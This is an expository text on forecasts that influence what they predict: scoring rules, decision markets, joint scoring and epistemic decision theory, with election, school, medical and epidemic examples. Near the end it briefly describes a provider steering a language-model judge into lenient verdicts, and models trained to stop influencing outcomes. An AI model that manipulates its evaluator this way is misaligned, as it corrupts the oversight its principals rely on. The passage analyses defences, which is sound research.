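A forecaster who knows the reaction function and maximises her expected score chooses her report for its effects. Her payment rule and her desires are the same as when she forecast rain. She already preferred predictable outcomes then, but she couldn't use her report to bring them about.

She still doesn't care whether the bank fails. Suppose depositors' reactions were the mirror image of those described above, so that the correct forecasts were 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and a forecast of zero left only a 5.4% chance of failure. Under the same rule, she would publish zero and help to save the bank. In both cases she pushes towards the outcome she can make more nearly certain.

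If she does have a stake in the outcome, it now affects what she reports. The value of rain to the farmer cancelled when she compared reports, but if an event is worth v to a forecaster and her report changes its probability, the expected value of her stake is v × f(p), which depends on the report. It adds v × f′(p) to the influence term. Three petrol forecasters who agree about how drivers behave will therefore disagree in print:

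| Value to her of a shortage | Best report | True probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.62 |
| +1 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

In principle, the newspaper could use this to make the forecaster with no stake honest. If it fined her 0.40 points whenever a shortage occurred, the fine would cancel the extra points a shortage would earn her at a report of 0.6, making 0.6 her best report. But to set the fine, the newspaper would have to know that 0.6 was the correct forecast, which is what it was paying her to find out.

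## How much do real forecasts move what they predict?

The slope of 0.3 in the petrol example was only an illustration. With a slope of 0.01, the forecaster's best report would be within half a percentage point of the truth, and her motives would hardly matter. Researchers who study real forecasts rarely measure a slope. They usually compare how people behave after seeing different forecasts, so converting their results into slopes requires extra assumptions and gives only rough estimates.

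Forecasts affect events in two ways. Readers may believe a forecast and change their behaviour, as depositors do when they start a bank run. Or an institution may act on the forecast, as a government does when it imposes social distancing because the forecast exceeds a threshold. In the second case, the forecast can affect people who never hear of it.

### Voters who see the odds

A poll can fulfil its own prediction if people move towards whichever side it shows ahead, which political scientists call a bandwagon effect. David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra, in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, tested this on a diverse national sample. They randomly gave people different figures for public support for three policies, or for the probability that the policies would pass. The poll figures changed people's views, but the probabilities had no effect. Low public support made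 people less favourable to a policy, but high support didn't make them more favourable.

A poll could move opinion far from where it started only if each shift caused another. LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes an experiment that looked for such a loop by telling respondents how earlier respondents had answered. People who saw these results held much the same opinions as people who didn't, which suggests a slope close to zero. On vaccination, however, people who changed their idea of what others thought tended to move towards the majority, which is some sign of a bandwagon effect.

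Turnout may be easier to move than opinion. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, first asked 4,151 people in a survey panel about an imaginary Senate race. Some read that their preferred candidate would get 55% of the vote, and others read that she had an 87% chance of winning, though both figures described the same race. People given the vote share expected her to get 56.5% of the vote, while people given the probability expected 64.6%, so the probability made the race look much less close than it was.

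The researchers then gave 1,171 people from an online panel $15 each to play five rounds of a simulated election. Each player belonged to a team, could pay $1 to vote, and won or lost $2 depending on whether the team won. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning, which the researchers had chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1) for every 20 points the probability was further from 50%. The vote share had no detectable effect, unlike in Simon's 1954 example, where supporters stayed at home because of a published vote share.

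The players weren't calculating carefully. A player who cared just about the money should have voted only if her chance of deciding the result was at least one in four. Westwood and colleagues told another 238 players that they were in groups of different sizes, from about 30 to 500 members, but group size made no difference to how they reacted. Players seem to have had a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, and a lopsided forecast weakened it.

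Lower turnout doesn't change who wins unless it reduces one side's vote more. Players in the game responded similarly whether their team was ahead or behind, so it gave no evidence of such a difference. Westwood and colleagues suspect that real forecasts hurt the leader more. In their survey, probabilities increased people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead, and in 2016 the audience for such forecasts leaned towards Hillary Clinton's party.

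The slope depends almost entirely on this imbalance. Suppose a candidate has 51% support, 60% of each side would normally vote, and her final vote share is uncertain by about three points (one standard deviation). If the published forecast is 50%, she has a 63% chance of winning. Raising it to 70% cuts turnout among her supporters by 3.4 points, as in the game. Here are rough estimates of what follows, for three possible reactions among her rival's supporters:

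| Fall in rival's turnout (points) | Her chance after a 70% forecast | Slope | Score-maximizing report | True chance after that report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 63% | 0 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| 2.4 | 57% | −0.28 | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| 0 | 44% | −0.96 | 54.5% | 58.8% |

The last two columns assume a straight-line reaction and a forecaster paid by the quadratic score. Even at the steepest slope, she misreports by only about four points, because the reaction pulls the race towards 50%, where she has little to gain from influencing it. The calculation also assumes that every voter sees the forecast and behaves like a player in the game, so the real slopes are probably closer to zero.

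Evidence from actual elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls, but an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the result than a forecast does. They also cite field experiments in which phone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people reached. Postcards had no effect in the experiments that used them, including *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017), but nobody can check whether voters read them.

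A forecast can also move other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, because partial vote counts had biased its model's estimate. The Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Financial experts thought traders were preparing for higher inflation under a Republican House. The Republicans lost. This is only one episode, but it suggests that a mistaken forecast can move prices without changing the event it predicts.

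A forecast may change an outcome by influencing a single official. James Comey, the FBI director in 2016, later said he had been certain Clinton would win when he told Congress he was reopening the investigation into her emails. If published forecasts helped make him certain, their effect on him could have outweighed their effect on thousands of discouraged voters, and an experiment on voters would never detect it.

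### A warning sent to schools

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction used its Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and label the pupil low, moderate or high risk. It sent these forecasts to schools, where counsellors used the labels to decide which new pupils needed attention first. If this worked, labelling pupils high risk would make the label less accurate, because they would get help and graduate on time.

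In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 pupils in four year groups. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. These rates show that the system sorted pupils well, but not whether its labels affected graduation.

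To find out, the researchers compared pupils just either side of each cut-off between labels. These pupils have almost the same score, so if one group graduates more often, the label is the likely reason. Among 1,888 pupils near the upper cut-off, a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Among 2,746 pupils near the lower cut-off, a moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have helped or may have had no effect.

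We can estimate a rough slope by treating each label as a forecast equal to the graduation rate of the pupils who received it. Changing a label from moderate to high then lowers the forecast by about 13 points and raises graduation by 4.8 points, a slope of about −0.37, with a confidence interval from about −0.9 to +0.15. If schools responded smoothly, a slope of −0.37 would allow an error of about nine points in a forecast near 75%.

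However, schools responded to labels, and a pupil's label switched to high risk when his score fell below about 0.755. Suppose a pupil has an 80% chance of graduating with a moderate label, and the high-risk label would raise that chance by the estimated 4.8 percentage points. A forecaster scored by the quadratic rule would expect 0.68 from an honest report of 0.80. If she reported 0.75 instead, the pupil would be labeled high risk and his chance would rise to 84.8%. Her expected score would rise to 0.72, even though her forecast would be about ten percentage points too low. Her score improves because the extra help makes his graduation more certain, which also benefits the pupil.

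The real scores were also too pessimistic, but influence can't be the main reason. White pupils with a score of around 0.35, for example, graduated about 80% of the time, and a label that adds five points doesn't explain a 45-point gap. The department's models were also trained on the records of earlier pupils, and their scores weren't selected for their effects on schools.

An institution may also do very little with a forecast. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that Wisconsin gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores and kept no systematic data on what they did. The department advised schools to look at high-risk pupils first, but one school might have offered tutoring and another nothing. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also describe a federal trial of a similar system in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, which randomly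 assigned the system to roughly half the schools. After a year, the system had slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools reached similar conclusions.

### A prognosis that withholds treatment

Doctors often have firmer rules for acting on a prediction, and some rules reserve treatment for the patients with the best prospects. In small-cell lung cancer, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid aggressively treating patients they expect to die soon anyway. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a rule can harm patients while the model behind it appears to work well.

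In one example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts who will survive six months, and decides to treat only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

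Some invented figures show why the usual check misses this. Suppose that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without. The model learns from past records, when everyone received treatment, so it predicts 60% and 40%. The hospital treats patients whose predicted survival is above 50%:

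| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that the model predicts better prospects for a randomly chosen survivor than for a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. AUC rises after the hospital adopts the model because the policy widens the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

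Calibration does reveal the change, because the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it makes no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changes, or it changes only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. If nothing else has changed, a loss of calibration is therefore a rough measure of a model's influence, but it doesn't show whether that influence was good. If doctors use a model to direct heart drugs to high-risk patients and the drugs work, the model will also lose calibration and its AUC may fall, so a hospital that withdrew it for poor accuracy would harm its patients.

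The obvious remedy for lost calibration is to refit the model to recent records. In the radiotherapy example, the refitted model would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours. The hospital would keep withholding treatment, so the prediction would be correct and the model would be performatively stable. An honest forecaster scored by the quadratic rule would also prefer withholding treatment, since she expects 0.68 points for a patient with a 20% chance of survival and only 0.52 for one with a 40% chance.

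The argument rests on proofs and simulations, not patient data. The simulations produced harmful models whose AUC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1, under quite ordinary treatment effects, but they don't show how many hospitals use such a model. To measure how much the predictions affect patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors can see them and comparing how those doctors' patients fare. This would give a difference in survival, as Wisconsin's cut-offs did for graduation.

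### Epidemics and short horizons

An epidemic forecast can work by both routes at once, since people may choose to stay at home and the government may order them to. In early 2020, Imperial College London published projections that millions of people would die in Britain and the United States without social distancing. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, point out that both countries took significant national measures only after these projections, and that the epidemic then departed from the worst case. The projections described what would happen if nobody acted, so this wasn't strictly a failed forecast.

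It is hard to measure how much of the response was due to the forecasts, because people also react to the illness around them. Record and Pershing separated the two effects in a standard epidemic model. The peak was about 8% lower than with no response when their simulated population reduced its contacts in response to current infections, and about 12% lower when it responded to a continually updated forecast of the peak.

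In the simulation, about 67% of the population would be infected at the peak if nobody responded, so a 12% reduction lowers the peak by about eight percentage points. That gives a rough average slope of −0.12. But if people would otherwise have reacted to current infections, the forecast itself lowered the peak by only about three points, for a slope of about −0.04. The simulated disease is extremely contagious, and the error formula doesn't apply directly because the size of a peak isn't a probability.

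Forecasters can limit their influence on what they predict by looking only a few weeks ahead. Many of the people who will die of an infectious disease in the next fortnight have already caught it, so publishing the forecast can't prevent those infections. According to *Future behaviours decision-making regarding travel avoidance during COVID-19 outbreaks*, most reliable COVID-19 forecasts covered new cases over the following weeks, while later peaks and rebounds were difficult to predict, partly because people's behaviour changed and partly because of gaps in what scientists knew about the virus and immunity. A short horizon weakens a forecast's influence whatever the forecaster's reason for choosing it, but it also leaves governments less time to act.

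Forecasters can instead include people's reactions in the model. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* compared models that had predicted COVID-19 deaths in the United States for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Of the features it examined, letting transmission change as people responded to risk helped most over long horizons. A simple model with this and a few other features performed about as well as the best in the set. Most of that gain could come from predicting how people respond to deaths and infections, so it doesn't measure how strongly they respond to forecasts.

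Record and Pershing also tried inflating and deflating their simulated forecasts. If people responded quickly enough, an exaggerated forecast lowered the peak further than an accurate one, and an understated forecast raised it. A forecaster who wants fewer infections therefore has a reason to exaggerate, even if nobody scores her forecasts. Record and Pershing mention that the public's trust depends on the forecasts it has already seen, so exaggerating could reduce that trust, but their simulation leaves this out.

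## What changes when the forecast is used to choose an action?

The newspaper wanted an honest forecast of a petrol shortage and did not want to cause one. Other clients ask for forecasts because they want to change what happens. For example, a firm that can run only one of two advertising campaigns may ask an expert how likely each is to reach its sales target.

The firm needs a decision rule, which turns the expert's forecasts into a choice of action or a probability for each action. It also needs a decision scoring rule, which sets the expert's payment when her forecasts determine what the firm does. The payment can depend on her forecasts, the firm's action, how likely the firm was to take that action, and the outcome.

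Suppose the forecaster believes that campaign A has a 60% chance of success and campaign B a 10% chance. The firm runs whichever campaign she rates higher and pays her the quadratic score for her forecast about that campaign. It pays nothing for the other forecast, because it will never find out how the other campaign would have done.

| Report for A | Report for B | Campaign | Chance of success | Expected score |
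|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 60% | 0.52 |
| 0 | 0.1 | B | 10% | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | B | 10% | 0.10 |

If she is honest, the firm runs A and her expected score is 0.52. If she calls A hopeless, the firm runs B instead, and its chance of success falls from 60% to 10%. Her expected score rises to 0.82 because she can accurately forecast that B will probably fail.

The campaign expert prefers predictable outcomes, as the petrol forecaster did, but here the preference does more harm. The petrol forecaster stopped exaggerating at 0.675 because she was scored on the number she exaggerated. The campaign expert lies about A, but the firm then runs B, so she is scored only on what she said about B, which was true. She could also get the firm to run B by overrating it, but that lie would lower her score by 0.72 points.

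Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right about the actions the principal might take, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions the principal would not take. In their example, a forecaster predicts a terrible jam on a road where traffic is hard to predict. The drivers all switch to a road where it is easier to predict. She forecasts the traffic there correctly, and nobody learns that her first forecast was false.

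### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. A firm opens one prediction market for each action, and traders forecast what would happen if the firm took it. When trading ends, the firm chooses an action using the final forecasts, settles that action's market and cancels the rest.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how using a forecast to choose an action can go wrong. A company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market puts solar at 2/3 and wind at 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If she only corrects the solar forecast, the company will choose wind, and she will earn nothing because she didn't improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company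 will choose solar, and she will expect to earn 2/9 of a point. The company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

This trader wants the company to take the action that earlier traders were most wrong about, rather than the most predictable one, because that is where she can improve the forecast.

In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that, with a single expert and a principal who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule can make complete honesty the expert's only best report. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the principal won't take. Any given report earns them the same expected payment, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief.

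With one expert, the firm can still pursue the weaker goal of choosing the right action and getting an honest forecast about that action. The two-point bonus that stopped an employee from sabotaging her firm's product works here too. If the firm adds 2 points for a successful campaign, the expert expects 0.52 + 1.20 = 1.72 from A and 0.82 + 0.20 = 1.02 from B, so she wants the firm to run A.

The bonus doesn't help in a decision market, which pays each trader only for improving on the previous forecast. The bonus is part of both forecasts' scores, so it cancels. Other strictly proper rules have the same problem, because under any of them an honest trader expects to gain from correcting a wrong forecast and gains nothing from repeating a right one.

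### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best only if the principal has some chance of taking each action, whatever the traders report, a condition they call full support. When it holds, dividing the score by the probability with which the principal chose the action corrects the traders' incentives.

Suppose the firm runs the higher-rated campaign with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1:

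| Reports for A and B | Chance of success | Expected score, unweighted | Expected score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 55% | 0.55 | 1.34 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 15% | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Random choice alone doesn't make her honest, because the firm will rarely test her lie about A. The weights multiply her score for the less likely campaign by ten, which makes up for the firm running it only one time in ten. Her expected total is therefore the same as if the firm ran both campaigns and scored both forecasts. Steering the firm towards B can't raise that total, and lying about A lowers it by 0.72.

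Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark just one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and dividing its mark by that chance.

To keep the expert honest, the firm must sometimes run a campaign that it expects to fail. It can do this less often, but the payments then become more extreme. If it runs B, the lower-rated campaign, one time in a hundred, its chance of success is 59.5%, almost as high as if it always ran A. But whenever it runs B, it must multiply the expert's score by 100, so she receives 98 points if B fails and loses 62 if it succeeds. An expert who dislikes risk may distort her reports when the stakes are this large.

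The firm must also keep its promise to run B even after hearing that B will probably fail. A hospital could hardly keep a similar promise to give a treatment that its expert had just called useless.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated decision markets with software agents that learned by trial and error to raise their scores. A principal tried to pick a "red" urn from two urns, and each agent had private evidence about them. When the principal chose at random and the scores were weighted, the agents quickly learned to report accurately, and together they learned as efficiently as a single agent that had all the evidence. When the principal always took the urn that looked best, the agents learned to manipulate the choice. The principal's decisions were still often surprisingly good, so a rule that rewards manipulation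 doesn't always lead to bad decisions.

### An expert who cares about the decision

So far the expert has cared only about her score. Boutilier considers an expert who also has a private interest in what the principal does. An example is a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on choosing a venue and whose relative owns a banquet hall. The mayor's decision doesn't change the weather, so the forecast can be checked against the outcome whichever venue the mayor picks.

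Suppose the mayor will hire the hall if the forecast probability of rain is above 0.5, and the booking is worth 0.3 points to the forecaster. The forecaster believes that the probability is 0.4. An honest report has an expected score of 0.52. A report just above 0.5 lowers the expected score to about 0.50 but secures the booking, for a total of about 0.80.

Boutilier's remedy is a "compensation rule", which subtracts from the forecaster's score whatever the decision is worth to her. If the mayor deducts 0.3 points whenever he hires the hall, the deduction cancels her benefit and leaves her with the plain quadratic score. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule is a proper score, not necessarily the quadratic one, minus the decision's value to the forecaster. The mayor doesn't have to reveal his threshold in advance, as long as he promises to make the deduction that fits his decision.

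She may prefer not to forecast. If the booking were worth 0.8 to her and she expected the mayor to hire the hall anyway, she would do better to say nothing than to accept an expected 0.52 after the deduction. If the mayor can't compel her to take part, he has to pay her more.

The mayor must also know what the booking is worth to her. Suppose he deducts 0.25 when the true value is 0.3. She still gains 0.05 from a booking, and a misreport of size d lowers her expected score by 2d², so she will lie only if her belief is within about 16 percentage points of the threshold. These lies do limited damage because the mayor is nearly indifferent between the venues that close to the threshold. Boutilier derives general limits on the expert's gain from lying, the size of the lie and the principal's loss.

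### Selling the expert a share

A compensation rule cancels an interest the expert already has, while the two-point bonus gives her a new one. The bonus works for the reason given earlier with the menu of tickets.

The menu's starting balance, −1 for success and +1 for failure, is like having sold two shares in the campaign's success: she loses 1 point on each if it succeeds. Reporting 0.1 for B buys back only 0.4 of a share, so she is still 1.6 points better off if B fails. The bonus cancels the starting position and leaves her with only the shares she buys. Reporting 0.6 for A buys 2.4 shares for 0.72 points. She expects them to pay 1.44, so her expected profit is 0.72. Reporting 0.1 for B buys 0.4 of a share for 0.02 points, with an expected payout of 0.04 and an expected profit of 0.02.

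Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that, when the principal always follows the expert's recommendation, any proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project, apart from some edge cases. The share prices can't depend on the action she recommends. If she owns a positive number of shares, she wants to recommend the best action. If the principal offers shares at a range of prices, the number she buys reveals what she thinks the project is worth.

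The expert reveals only the average profit of the product she recommends. Suppose one product will certainly earn £1 million, while another is equally likely to earn nothing or £2 million. To give her a strict reason to say which kind of product she is recommending, the firm would need a payment curve that bends between the two cases. An honest expert would then earn more from some products than from others with the same average profit. She would still recommend the product that pays her more even if its average profit were slightly lower, so the firm would get the wrong advice.

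The plain quadratic score is an extreme case. If the best action had ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast of its result would have an expected score of 0.1, while an honest forecast for a disastrous action with a certain result would score 1.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves a theorem that covers ordinary scoring rules, scoring rules for decisions, and sales in which only the buyer knows what the goods are worth to him. In each case, the amount an honest person expects to receive must be a convex function of their private information. For a share scheme, this function must also never decrease as the project's expected value rises.

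Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their result to several experts, with the added condition that nobody may short shares. Someone who has sold shares she doesn't own will profit if the project goes badly, so she has a reason to recommend a bad one.

### Setting two experts against each other

A principal with two experts can remove their stake in the decision without randomising or selling shares. *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes a zero-sum contest between the experts. In a simple version, each receives her own score minus the other's.

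Suppose both experts believe that A has a 60% chance of success and B has a 10% chance, and the firm uses the higher of their two forecasts for each campaign. If both are honest, the firm runs A and each expects to gain nothing. The same would be true if the firm ran B, so neither cares which campaign it picks. If one expert gives A a 0% chance, the firm follows the other's forecast and runs A, and the expert who lied expects to lose 0.72. If both give A a 0% chance, either can expect to gain 0.72 by telling the truth instead. An expert who overrates B to get it chosen also expects to lose, because the firm then runs B and scores her forecast for it.

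*Joint Scoring Rules* proves that experts in such a contest have no incentive to influence the decision, and that no other kind of joint scoring achieves this. The principal can always take the best action, and choosing at random becomes an optional way to get honest forecasts about the other actions. In toy-environment experiments, models trained on a zero-sum objective didn't learn to influence outcomes even where the environment rewarded it. Zero-sum training also reduced this behaviour in a model that had already learned it, faster and further than just removing the reward.

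I think the method is most vulnerable when one expert knows more than the other. Suppose the second expert mistakenly rates A at 0.4 and B at 0.5. If the first expert reports the truth, the firm runs A and she expects to win by 0.08. If she repeats the mistaken 0.4 for A, the firm runs B and she expects to win by 0.32, because her rival's forecast for B is further from the truth. The last trader in the solar and wind market had the same incentive to misreport.

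### Conditional forecasts are not enough

All of these experts except the weather forecaster make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if the principal takes a particular action. Climate scientists do the same when they project temperatures under different levels of pollution. When no single probability was right, the COVID-19 forecaster could still give a correct conditional forecast.

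Boeken and colleagues prove when this works. Let Y be the outcome, A the action and F the forecast. The forecast must not change the chance of the outcome once we know the action:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where "do" means that we consider the effect of issuing the forecast. The condition holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. It fails if people read a COVID-19 forecast and stay at home whatever the government does. If we know only which things can affect which, the forecaster can count on having a correct conditional forecast exactly when the forecast has no such second route to the outcome.

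For the cancer hospital's patients with fast-growing tumours, a conditional forecast would give a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. Both numbers would stay correct whatever the hospital did, but once it stopped giving these patients radiotherapy, it would get no new evidence about the 40%.

Under this condition, the expert's report can't change the probabilities she is trying to state. An ordinary strictly proper rule can still reward a false report, because the report affects which of those probabilities the principal tests.

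The impossibility theorem of Boeken and colleagues covers more than lies like the one about campaign A. If the principal's way of choosing is unrestricted, ordinary scoring rules can't guarantee an honest forecast even about the action he takes. Suppose the firm prefers B because it is cheaper, but will run it only if its chance of success is at least 20%, and will otherwise run A. If the expert honestly reports 0.1 for B, the firm runs A and her expected score is 0.52. If she reports 0.2, the firm runs B and her expected score is 0.80. She therefore expects a higher score if she lies about the campaign that the firm then runs.

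The proof generalises this trick. It needs a case that is easy to score well on, a harder case, and a false forecast of the easy case that scores better than a true forecast of the hard one. There is then a way of choosing an action that leads to the hard case after any correct forecast and to the easy case after the false one.

The theorem also applies to the two-point bonus. Suppose a cautious firm runs A only when the forecast for A is at least 0.7. If the expert reports honestly, the firm runs B and the expert expects 1.02. If the expert reports 0.7 for A, the firm runs A and the expert expects 1.70. The bonus worked earlier because the firm always ran the campaign that the expert rated higher.

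A principal can therefore do better by committing to a known way of choosing. Boeken and colleagues' first solution is for a principal who always takes the action with the highest expected value and knows that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some minimum amount. He pays the expert the value he actually obtains, plus a bonus for accuracy that never exceeds that minimum. In the campaign example, suppose success is worth 1 and the firm knows that the expected values of A and B differ by more than 0.4. If the bonus is the quadratic score rescaled to run from 0 to 0.4, the expert expects to receive 0.90 if the firm runs A and 0.46 if it runs B.

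This rule can strictly reward an honest forecast of every detail about the chosen action, not just its average value. It doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, because their theorem allows for actions that are almost equally good. The smaller the known gap between the actions' values, the smaller the reward for accuracy has to be.

The second repair extends the two-city penalty for petrol forecasts. If the firm runs its chosen campaign in n separate towns and it succeeds in a share s of them, the firm can charge an expert who forecast p a penalty of

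(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average, the second term removes the part of the error due to luck. An honest expert then expects a penalty of zero for either campaign, so she gains nothing by steering the firm towards B. But the penalty also gives her no reason to tell the truth about A, because if she calls A hopeless, the firm won't test that forecast.

### A stake given on purpose

Of these remedies, weighted scores and zero-sum contests between equally informed experts leave an expert indifferent to which action the principal takes, while shares in the project make her want it to succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem shows that when a single expert advises a principal who always follows her recommendation, only shares give her a strict incentive to advise well.

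The shareholder's interest in success makes honest advice her best choice, whereas the farmer's interest in rain was incidental and had no effect on her report. The shareholder chooses her report for its effect on the decision, and the principal wants her to because they benefit from the same outcomes.

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies a principal who rewards an agent for accuracy and also uses the agent's report to decide what to authorise. The agent gains from what the principal authorises, so the approval rule that would serve the principal best also stops the scoring rule from being proper. That approval rule creates a conflict of interest, which the principal then has to manage.

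*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) considers advisers who can influence the record of whether their advice worked. In one example, a client wants to move a computer system, and several providers submit plans and forecasts. A single language model could read the reports, choose a provider, judge the result and set the payment. A provider might then write a report that leads the model to judge the work leniently.

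Della Penna shows that honesty remains the adviser's best choice if its advantage over the best lie is greater than D + 2Lε. Here D is the adviser's private interest in the decision, L is the most the payment can change with the verdict, and ε is the most the report can shift the verdict's probabilities. Suppose the advantage is 0.72 points, D is 0.3 and L is 2. If the report can shift the verdict's probabilities by 5 percentage points, the threshold is 0.5 and the condition holds. If it can shift them by 20 points, the threshold rises to 1.1 and the condition fails.

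Larger payments can outweigh a provider's interest in the decision, because they increase the advantage of honesty while D stays the same. They don't help when the provider can influence the verdict, because L increases in the same proportion. At 20 points of influence, 2Lε is 0.8, which is more than 0.72, and multiplying both by the same factor doesn't change that. Della Penna would therefore let a provider's report affect the choice of provider, but judge the work by evidence the provider didn't supply, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

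## Is holding a belief, and not just reporting it, a choice?

The experts in the last section chose what to report while their beliefs stayed the same. But a belief can have effects even if the person who holds it never reports it. For example, a climber who doubts her grip may be more likely to slip. If a forecaster can choose a report for its effects, perhaps she can choose a belief for its effects too.

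Hardly anyone can choose a belief at will. If someone offers you £1,000 on a dry day to believe that it's raining, you can say you believe it, but you can't make yourself believe it. Philosophers who compare beliefs with choices usually set this difficulty aside. Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, suggests treating the comparison as a way of evaluating people's beliefs from outside, which doesn't require anyone to have chosen them.

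### Accuracy as the value of a belief

Epistemic decision theory applies the mathematics of choice to beliefs, with accuracy in place of money or happiness. A strictly proper scoring rule measures accuracy. I'll use the squared gap between a belief and the truth, as in the Brier score, and call it the error.

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce used this idea to defend the laws of probability without mentioning bets. Like de Finetti with his penalties, he proved that if a person's beliefs break these laws, some other set of beliefs would be more accurate whatever happens. His proof covered a range of accuracy measures, and he took it to show that such beliefs are defective as representations of the world. He defended the argument again in 2009. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 that accuracy also supports conditionalization, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light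 of new evidence. Richard Pettigrew's 2016 book extended the approach to other rules, such as matching your beliefs to known chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that these arguments are mainly about what rationality requires of beliefs themselves, but also cover activities such as gathering evidence.

The early arguments all assumed that a belief doesn't affect whether it is true. Savage had similarly assumed that an act doesn't affect which state of the world is actual, and his theory leads to absurd conclusions when that assumption fails. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein give the example of someone deciding whether to turn on the oven, who takes the possible states to be "I eat well tonight" and "I go hungry". In either state she would save money on gas by leaving the oven off,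 so by Savage's theory she should never cook.

### Leap, Promotion and Imps

In 2013, Greaves dropped the assumption and asked which beliefs would then be the most accurate. In her Leap case, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of clearing it equals his confidence that he will. The reaction function is f(q) = q, so every belief is a fixed point. If he is 70% confident, his expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. At confidence q, the expected error is q(1 − q), which is highest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. If Bob wants only to be accurate, he should therefore be certain that he will clear the chasm or certain that he will fall, since both beliefs are equally accurate.

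In the Promotion example, Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence. She can't hide what she thinks, so her chance of promotion is 1 minus her confidence that she will get it. If she is 80% confident, her chance is 20% and her expected squared error is 0.52. Her expected squared error is lowest, at 0.25, when her confidence is 50%, which is also the only fixed point, where her confidence equals her chance of promotion.

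In the Imps example, Emily is in a garden with a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her confidence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out in a minute with probability 1 − x/2. She knows this and sets her confidence that each will come out to the same value.

| Belief in the child in front of her | Belief in each of the other ten | Error about the first child | Expected error about the other ten | Total |
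|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 2.40 | 2.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

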